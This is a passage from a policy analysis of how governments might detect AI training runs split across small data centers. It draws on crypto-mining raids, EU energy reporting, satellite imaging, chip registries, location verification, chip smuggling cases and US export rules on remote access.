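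Odoğlu's *İran polisi* (2026) reports that police seized another 7,556 machines in four months of operations that summer. At that rate, they would need about 30 years to seize 700,000, although the electricity company also seizes machines. On December 2, Iran's parliament approved the first article of a bill that would make illegal miners forfeit their machines and pay two to four times the value of the power they used. Repeat offenders could go to prison, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

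### What carries over to AI

The searches in Malaysia and Iran found very small sites. For some of them, the table shows how many H100s the same power could run, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Iranian officials say a mining machine draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts, so the estimates use the midpoint, 2.75, except for Tehran Province, where the distributor gave the total power. The Kajang figures come from the Energy Commission's *ST Seizes Bitcoin Machines Worth Over RM2 Million* (2022), and the Johor figures from The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

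| Sites found | Number of sites | Machines per site | Power per site | H100s on the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahvaz, Iran, July 2025 | 1 | 108 | 300 kW | 210 |
| Kajang, Malaysia, October 2022 | 5 | 70 | 190 kW | 140 |
| Malaysian raids, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 | 25 | 70 kW | 50 |
| Johor, Malaysia, July 2026 | 4 | 18 | 50 kW | 35 |
| Tehran Province, Iran | 104 | 14 | 32 kW | 23 |
| Alborz Province, Iran, March to June 2025 | 26 | 6 | 18 kW | 13 |

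The smallest of these are about the size of the 16-H100 clusters that would have to be registered under MIRI's treaty. A regulator might conclude that an ordinary police force could find even those.

But most of these miners were caught because they stole electricity. A utility can compare how much power it sends down a street with how much its customers there pay for, and a mismatch shows it roughly where to look. ForkLog's *Nearly 400,000 Illegal ASIC Miners Discovered in Iran* describes another common abuse, in which miners pose as factories to get a cheaper rate. A customer who pays full price for all their power creates no such mismatch.

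An AI developer has much less reason to steal electricity than a crypto miner does. The mining machines that Malaysia's Energy Commission seized in Kajang were worth about $1,400 each, and such a machine uses about $1,900 of electricity a year at an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Free power therefore more than halves a miner's first-year costs. An H100 costs about $31,000 and uses $1,000 of electricity a year, so stealing power would save a developer about 3% of the chip's price annually, which is too little to justify the risk of losing the chip.

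Heat, noise and overloaded wires can reveal a mine even if it isn't stealing electricity, but people notice them only where they are unusual. One mining machine uses as much electricity as 12 Iranian homes, so a dozen in an empty house stand out. An official at Tavanir, Iran's state power company, said illegal mines were especially hard to identify in large industrial areas. In Malaysia, miners moved into a nearly empty shopping mall in early 2022 and stayed until a TikTok video of them spread, according to The Star. The machines were gone by early 2025.

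Iran's results allow a rough estimate of how often a search like this would catch part of a split training run. If investigators find a quarter of hidden machines in three years, the chance of finding any one site during a 100-day run is:

1 − 0.75^(100/1,095) ≈ 2.6%

The chance of finding at least one site is 23% if there are ten and 86% if there are 75. If paying customers are ten times harder to find, these chances fall to 2.6% and 18%. The tenfold figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the sites are independent and that finding sites is like finding machines. Still, it shows that splitting a run across more sites raises the risk of losing one. However, investigators who found one would see a small, legal-looking data center and might not suspect that there were others.

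### What the European Union asks for

The European Union relies on operators to report their electricity use rather than searching for it itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up the reporting scheme, which is mandatory for data centers with at least 500 kW of installed power for computing equipment. Operators file by May 15 each year. National governments may lower the threshold but not raise it, according to EUDCA, a data center trade association. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt.

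On July 2, 2026, the Commission published a new draft of the rules that would add a mandatory sustainability rating and label, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Data centers below 500 kW would still not have to take part, but could do so voluntarily, as the law firm Philip Lee explains. Operators would start producing labels in August 2027.

At 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server, 500 kW is enough for 392 H100s. To keep every site below the limit, the developer of the 29,000-chip example run would need about 75 sites:

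29,000 ÷ 392 ≈ 74

Arranging seventy-five leases would take a lot of work, but a training run at the AI Act's threshold needs only a tenth of the chips, so eight sites would be enough.

A limit in kilowatts also weakens as chips improve. With B200 servers like those in the Covenant-72B run, 500 kW can power the equivalent of about 630 H100s. The developer would then need 46 sites for the example run and five for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

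Annual reports also arrive late. If the example run lasted from January to April 2026, the operators would report its electricity use in May 2027. They report how much energy the data center used, which doesn't reveal whether its computers were training a model or storing files. Still, the reports would give investigators a list of sites to check, and the Commission also enforces the AI Act, so it holds both the energy reports and the AI Act records. The public sees only aggregated data on a Commission dashboard.

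### What satellites can see

Analysts can estimate a data center's power from satellite images without relying on anyone to report it honestly. They count the chillers and fans, which usually stand outdoors or on the roof, to estimate how much heat the building has to get rid of. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so they can then estimate its power. Epoch AI uses satellite images for its data center tracker, together with permits and company statements.

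This works well for giant sites. Judging by their share of the world's AI compute, the sites in the tracker average at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, while each of the ten sites in the example run has 2,900.

A 4 MW data center in an existing warehouse might add a transformer and a row of cooling units, much like a cold store or a small factory. Analysts could see the equipment in a good image, but they would need a reason to look there. As a rough judgment, satellite searches stop being practical somewhere below 10 MW. Above that, repeated images would catch most conversions that involve construction. A list of old mines would narrow the search, but the one the EIA compiled in 2024 was far from complete.

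Thermal images from space are much coarser than the ones Malaysian police get from drones. Landsat, the US government's Earth-imaging program, measures heat in squares about 100 meters across, or one hectare. A 1 MW data center gives off 100 watts per square meter averaged over that area, but most of the heat leaves as warm air that the satellite doesn't pick up. Suppose a tenth of it warms the roof and the equipment. A surface loses very roughly 20 watts per square meter for each degree that it is warmer than its surroundings, so the average rise is:

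100 × 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.5°C

Ordinary roofs differ from each other by more than that. At 10 MW on the same hectare, the rise would be about 5°C, which an analyst could probably notice on a cool night. These figures are estimates from simple physics, not test results, but they suggest that the smallest site detectable in free thermal images is somewhere between 1 and 10 MW. Commercial satellites with sharper thermal cameras could detect smaller ones.

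A thermal camera can't distinguish a Bitcoin mine from an AI data center by the amount of heat, because both turn a megawatt of electricity into a megawatt of heat. A mine converted to AI was already hot, so its heat doesn't reveal the conversion. Drones have the same problem at closer range. They can find a few dozen machines in a house because the machines make it hotter than a house should be.

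### The meter on a converted mine

If a 40 MW Bitcoin mine switches to AI, its monthly electricity use may stay the same, because both uses run nearly around the clock and the grid connection limits both to 40 MW. A utility that checks only for unusual totals would then miss the switch.

The switch from mining to AI is easier to notice. Keel's site at Moses Lake, for example, will have used little power for many months between the two. A utility could flag any mine that nearly shuts down and later returns to its old load. This method fails if the owner converts one shed at a time, perhaps simply to keep earning from the rest.

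Hourly readings could show a lasting difference. Miners often switch off when electricity is expensive. At TeraWulf's 2025 earnings of about $0.7 million per megawatt a year, mining brings in:

$700,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $80 per megawatt-hour

When power costs more than that, a miner who pays the market price saves money by shutting down. One megawatt runs about 700 H100s, which would rent for around $1,400 an hour at $2 per chip, so their owner would keep them on through nearly any price spike. A former mine that starts running through hours when electricity costs $300 per megawatt-hour is therefore probably doing something other than mining.

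This test costs little because utilities already have the readings, and it works for a mine of any size. However, it only works if the mine used to cut its power use when prices rose, and some mines don't do this because they buy power at a fixed rate. The test could also miss a new tenant that agrees to switch off at peak times in exchange for cheaper power.

Converting a mine also changes its cooling, fiber and backup power, and each change leaves records. A city may issue a building permit for the cooling plant, a network company sells the fiber connection, and an environmental agency may have to approve diesel generators. These records would be ample evidence of a normal conversion like those at Lake Mariner and Moses Lake. A developer splitting a training run across many sites can manage with fewer of these changes. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the developer could leave out the generators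 and lease an ordinary network connection.

### Can power use reveal training?

Steady electricity use throughout the day and night is weak evidence that a site is training an AI model. A training run continues at the same level all night, while computers that answer users' questions tend to be busiest when the users are awake. But other work is also steady, such as processing a large archive of documents or producing synthetic data.

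Training can be easier to recognize from changes in power use over a few seconds. In ordinary training, all the chips compute at the same time and then wait for the network, so their power use rises and falls together. Most utility meters record only a total every 15 minutes or every hour, which averages out these swings. To detect them, an inspector would need an instrument on site that takes many readings per second.

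The new training methods leave different traces. Covenant-72B's contributors stopped computing for 70 seconds in each round to exchange updates. Even if the chips had used no power during the exchange, a 15-minute power reading would have dropped by only 8%. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips keep training during the exchange, so there is no long pause to detect, but the chips within each site still run their training steps in sync.

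Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when a government is trying to mislead inspectors. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the pattern of power use that each kind of work produces on those machines. This requires much more cooperation than reading a meter, and a hidden site wouldn't offer it.

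They see more promise in physically limiting the data that can enter and leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their outside connection is too slow to carry the gradients for training and can only carry answers to users. Since they proposed this in 2024, compression has made it harder by reducing the data that training has to send. Averaged over a round, a Covenant-72B contributor needed only about 13 Mbps up and 240 Mbps down. A limit would have to be well below those speeds to stop a similar run, and inspectors could only install it at sites they already knew about.

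### Where each method fails

The table gives the approximate size below which each method stops working. The satellite figures are the rough estimates above, and the figures for drones and stolen power come from the smallest sites that investigators in Malaysia and Iran have found.

| Method | Fails below | In H100s | Larger sites it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | About 10 MW | 7,000 | Sites inside existing industrial buildings |
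| Free thermal satellite images | 1 to 10 MW | 700 to 7,000 | Converted mines, which were already hot |
| EU energy reports | 0.5 MW | 390 | Defense sites and operators who don't report |
| Drones, noise and tips | About 20 kW | 13 | Sites where heat and noise are normal |
| Checks for stolen power | About 20 kW | 13 | Any site that pays its bills |
| Hourly meter readings | No fixed size | – | Sites that were never mines, or mines that ignored prices |

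Satellite photographs should find the example run's 40 MW site if it needed new construction. The ten 4 MW sites are probably too small to find this way, but in Europe all ten would have to report their energy use. The developer could instead split the run among 75 European sites of just under 0.5 MW. No method in the table would reliably find these sites if they were in industrial buildings and the developer paid for their power.

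Scher and Thiergart also expect covert data centers to be hard to detect. They recommend monitoring known data centers but relying mainly on tracking the chips, which come from a few suppliers and are present at a site no matter what the building looks like.

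## Tracking the chips

A developer can split a training run across small sites, but still has to buy or rent as many chips as a single-site run would need, and usually more, because splitting wastes some compute.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each site would draw about 6 MW, the power used by 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide a site that size. A search for data centers would also mostly find ones not used for AI, because AI used less than a fifth of data centers' power when they wrote in 2024. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

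### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares it to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, which follow the material from one facility to the next. For an AI chip, the record would need five kinds of entry:

1. **Manufacture.** The maker gives the chip a unique identity. A printed serial number is easy to change, so a secret key inside the chip is safer. Nvidia already builds such keys into its H100s.
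2. **Sale.** The seller reports the buyer and the address where the chip will go.
3. **Installation.** The owner confirms that the chip has arrived, and the regulator can check.
4. **Resale or removal.** The owner reports the new owner or address.
5. **Scrapping.** The owner proves that the chip no longer works. Otherwise a chip could leave the register as scrap and go back into service somewhere else.

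Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new research. Resale may be the hardest part to enforce. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. If every seller's duty ended with the sale, nobody would have to notice when a later owner moved the chips.

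In the example run, a registry would show one company with 29,000 H100s at ten addresses, and a regulator could ask what the chips were for. If the developer rented them from ten cloud companies instead, the registry would list ten owners with nothing to connect them.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A registry records where the owner says a chip is. A regulator can't rely on GPS to check this remotely, because the signals don't get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The main alternative is for a "landmark server" at a known place to send the chip a request, which the chip answers with a reply signed with its secret key, and to measure how long the exchange takes.

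No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light in fiber-optic cable covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a query is sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender. A cheater might use a faster route than ordinary fiber, such as a radio link, so a cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 km.

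Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Malaysia, and the chips respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. They can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away, because a cheater can't make a signal travel there and back that quickly. A slow response proves much less, because the chips might be far away, the network might be busy, or a cheater might have delayed the response.

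This precision is enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country, but not to tell one converted Bitcoin mine from another. Even a one-millisecond reply only shows that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark server, so the regulator would have to put a server inside the building to identify the site. The check also doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or which other chips it is working with, so all ten sites in the example run would pass.

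The method has two other weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a chip can't respond while switched off, so the method provides little information about chips in transit or storage. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in a warehouse, or in China. Someone then has to check in person or ask for a video tour, which is cheaper, but the owner could stage the tour or fake it with AI.

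IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, which would back up the signals with physical inspections, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

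### How chips went missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling cases are a good test of how well anyone can track the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and enough for 23 example runs. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it.

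In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. Epoch AI puts the shipments at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times what the example run needs. Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers had nowhere to store or use so many and sent most of them to China through brokers. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public.

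Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has not been part of that prosecution, but its case is the clearest example of what a registry could do. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. But comparing import records with an on-site count was enough to find it, and a registry would make that basic check routine.

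Smaller shipments are harder to catch this way. Hao Global, a Texas company, got 1,776 H100s into China, according to its plea deal, more than half the chips needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run lasting 100 days. Many dealers in China sell only dozens of chips a month. Inspections can also fail. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one broker's $120 million order because of its size, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

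In autumn 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California company over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, the servers would contain nearly 10,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes legitimate-looking companies, false labels and stopovers in Southeast Asia. Officials can find some of these routes in trade statistics. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that these data suggest $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia.

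Smugglers have to get their chips across a border, where customs officers keep records. A developer who splits a training run among American sites can buy the chips legally and never export them.

### How complete would a registry have to be?

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The example run's 29,000 chips were about 0.2% of that. The total is now much larger. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of those were probably running. Based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, they shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year.

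Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If shipments grew steadily at that rate, makers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026:

5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 22 million

That brings the total to about 42 million at the end of September, and it should pass 50 million by the end of the year. The example run now needs less than 0.07% of the world's stock.

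A registry that covered 99.9% of the stock in September would miss 42,000 H100-equivalents, 13,000 more than the example run needs. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips as the example, so even 99.99% coverage would miss enough for one. Losses from smuggling alone have been 3%, far more than the 0.1% or 0.01% that these registries would miss.

This is the worst case, because it assumes one developer has all the missing chips. In practice, they would have many owners, most of whom would have forgotten to file a form. The five biggest cloud companies, with 71% of the compute, would also be easy to register. But if their share is still about the same, everyone else has about 12 million H100-equivalents, and the registry would need to cover 99.8% of those to miss fewer than 29,000.

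A registry of AI chips would have a manageable number of entries. Data centers held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, and American states register more than ten times as many vehicles. But cars are easier to check than chips, because police can read their plates on public roads.

### Chips the registry would miss

If sales kept growing at the same rate, a registry that began in January 2027 and covered only new chips would include about 60% of the world's compute after one year and 85% after two. Even then, more than 50 million older H100-equivalents would be unregistered, over 1,700 times what the example run needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says AI hardware generally lasts several years, so a regulator would have to make owners declare the chips they already have. Location software could help with H100s, which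 have the secure hardware it needs, but an owner who wanted to hide chips wouldn't install it voluntarily.

Chinese-made chips are outside American control. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, enough for four or five example runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Only the Chinese government could register those, under its own rules or a treaty.

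Even a chip's manufacturer may not know who the customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI's count leaves out consumer graphics cards, and few governments would want to register the gamers who own them. Ethereum miners once owned millions of these cards. At its peak in 2022, their network made about 10^15 guesses per second, while Nvidia's RTX 3080, a good card of the time, made about 10^8. The network was equal to roughly ten million RTX 3080s. Each has about a sixteenth of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so together they had the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, enough for 20 example runs.

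In practice, the gap these cards create is minor. Replacing 29,000 H100s would take more than 460,000 of these cards, which would draw about 150 MW before cooling, compared with 40 MW for the example run. Each card has 10 GB of memory, too little to train a model of even one billion parameters without dividing it among several cards, as Pluralis did. Many of the cards have also worn out or gone to gamers since Ethereum mining ended. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone pooling consumer chips on a large scale. A former Ethereum mine that still has its cards could contribute to a small decentralized run but would add little to one near the legal thresholds.

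### Controls inside the chip

Governments could also ask for chips that measure or limit their own use. H100s already have counters that track how many operations they perform, but Nvidia designed these for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari describes a stronger design with 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops part of the chip until it receives a new license. Each block would need at most 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

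Such a meter would work better than any check on buildings for training runs split across several sites. A chip uses up its allowance at the same rate whatever the size of its site, so the owner would need licenses for the whole run. The regulator would still have to work out which chips had trained the same model and which had served ordinary customers.

The meter would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, that point would come in mid-2032 at the earliest. By then, if better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 2.5 a year, the example run would take about 190 H100s.

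Another idea is to limit how fast chips can communicate with chips outside an approved group. One proposal sets the limit at 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbps). Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo between distant sites used slower connections, so the limit would not have stopped it.

### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

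The quickest way for the Chip Security Act to become law is through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House has passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved another. Lawmakers are considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Congress has not yet settled the final text. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward informants, has passed the Senate but not the House.

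Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two faults in the committee's version of the bill. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so chips exported before December 2027 might not have to comply. It also calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the second point is sound, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow or move chips beforehand.

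For split training runs, the bigger problem is that the requirement applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If all ten of the example run's sites were in the United States, the bill would cover none of the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a route, investigated by CBS News, in which Chinese-owned companies in the United States bought Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. The bill would also miss the first step of that route, the purchase by companies in the United States.

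Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the data needed to estimate their location, according to Transformer. Nvidia's monitoring software is optional, so it can help an honest company keep track of its chips but won't find a smuggler's.

### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, says they told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Foster has an interest in tracking being feasible. But Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The association's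 claim therefore looks weak, at least for new chips.

Security is a more serious concern. Customers worry that a chip that reports to an outside server could also be used to spy on them or give hackers a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not access the models or data on it. That may be true of the software as designed, but a foreign customer would have to take it on trust. Allegations of secret tracking make that harder. According to heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, anonymous sources told Reuters that US officials had hidden trackers in some shipments. An open system that outsiders could examine would be easier to defend. CSET wants an independent organization to run the servers, which would also spare Nvidia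 from policing its own customers.

The campaigners answer privacy concerns by pointing out that chip operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which reveal more about a customer's work than the GPU's location by country. This is a good defense of location checks but a poor one of a full registry, which would give a government the owner and location of every AI chip and would be a valuable target for thieves and foreign spies.

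Off-switches are harder to justify to other countries. Whoever issued the licenses could shut down another country's data centers, and Ansari expects many governments to reject this. Several governments could share the power to switch chips off, but nobody has worked out the details. The Chip Security Act doesn't require an off-switch.

The remaining objection is that buyers who dislike tracking will turn to Chinese chips. For now, there are too few Chinese chips to meet that demand. Huawei made only 3% of the compute that the five largest suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and the other four are American. If tracking stopped all smuggling, chip makers would lose some sales, but smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock. The objection will be stronger if Huawei can make more chips, because a registry that drove buyers to Huawei would no longer cover them.

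## What landlords and cloud providers can see

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, but owners often rent their chips out, so a regulator has to ask the companies that host the chips who is using them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required some of those companies to find out whether their customers are Chinese.

### Landlords and clouds

A colocation landlord leaves its tenant to run the computers, while a cloud company runs them itself and rents them out, often by the hour. The table shows what each would normally know.

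| | Landlord | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The tenant, but not the tenant's customers | Whoever opened the account |
| Electricity | The whole hall | Each server |
| Chips in use | An estimate from the meter | Number, model and hours |
| How hard the chips are working | No | Often |
| Data leaving the site | Usually not, if the tenant buys its own connection | Amount, time and destination |
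| Code and training data | No | Not normally |

Cloud companies already collect most of this information to run their services. As Seferis and Fist explain, a provider has to know what hardware a customer wants, and for how long, to reserve it. The provider also tracks network traffic and energy use to keep the equipment working.

Most of the companies that converted mines are landlords. TeraWulf is one at both Hawesville and Lake Mariner, and Keel hopes to become one at Moses Lake. Core Scientific, Galaxy Digital and Cipher Mining also mainly lease out buildings. HIVE is a cloud provider, and so is IREN for most of its AI business.

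At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf, the landlord, can see how much power Fluidstack uses. Fluidstack can see what its machines are doing, but only its customer knows what the work is for. A landlord whose tenant draws 4 MW can work out that the hall holds roughly 2,900 H100s, but can't tell whether they are training a model or answering users' questions.

### What the remote access rule requires

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network didn't fall under export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip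 restrictions. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still regulates the chips rather than their rental. A company needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so a host can't protect itself by not asking about its customers.

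The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, the owner, operator, or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

A foreign landlord that never touches the chips could be an "owner" under this wording. It would have to learn about its tenant's customers from the tenant, so it would be wise to require that disclosure in the lease.

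### How much is significant?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing power is significant above 12,000,000 TPP, or total processing performance. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 16,000. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, which gives the same result. The limit is therefore:

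12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That many chips draw about 1 MW. At half their peak speed, they would take ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to perform 10^26, so the limit is low enough to catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model in one place. Each of the ten sites in the example run has nearly four times as many chips.

The rule also accounts for computing power split across sites by adding up the total for "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model with Google's Decoupled DiLoCo arguably fit this description, because they divide the training text among them and keep copies of the same model. An operator with several sites would know they were linked. But if a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten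 companies, no host would necessarily know about the other nine. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests they address how it adds sites together.

Computing for commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for users, doesn't require a license. This exception is harder for a host to check than a customer's nationality. A social media company might use the same chips for recommendations during the day and a language model at night, and its landlord would see only a steady electric load.

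The rule does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States, which leaves out the American sites of TeraWulf, Keel and CleanSpark. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Kentucky is never exported, even if the company rents it to a Chinese customer. The rule could apply to HIVE's mine in Sweden, where the 2,000 planned GPUs would be well above the limit if one Chinese company rented them all.

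Congress may close this gap. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use itself.

### Finding the parent company

BIS requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This is difficult for a small host. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) needed corporate records to trace the complex network of companies connecting Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips, to past Chinese state investment.

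Even Nvidia, with far more resources, has customers of this kind. In *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, Haslam (2026) reports that one of the two is among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and that the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent company.

Chip sellers have responded with simpler tests. Shortly before the rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Since the rule, some sellers have reportedly refused to supply newer AI cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

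The sellers' condition is much stricter than the law, which allows up to 750 H100s without a license. It could also work quickly, because a small cloud company that loses its supplier cannot stay in business. But the seller still has to trust what the cloud company says about who its customers are.

### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. It was based on President Trump's 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on President Biden's 2023 AI order.

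Cloud companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the business. They would also have had to tell the Department when a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had similar duties. Apparently, these duties would not have applied to a landlord who rented out only space and power.

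The Department hadn't finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it apparently never did. Customer identification has come back in narrower forms. Since January 2026, applications to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China can be considered case by case instead of facing a presumption of denial. To qualify, applicants must meet conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. The November rule then extended customer checks to data centers abroad.

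All of these rules concern foreign customers. If an American developer rented 2,900 H100s from each of ten American cloud companies, none of the ten would have had to report it, even under the 2024 proposal.

### Adding up the pieces

Seferis and Fist propose a way to catch such a developer. Providers would identify their customers and send records of large jobs to a central body, which would look for jobs that belong together. Their method has two stages.

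In the first stage, each provider sorts its customers' jobs using three measurements: the most operations the chips could perform in the time booked, the chips' speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits on all three or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds one or two limits is "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24 FLOP, so that providers also flag the pieces of a larger run.

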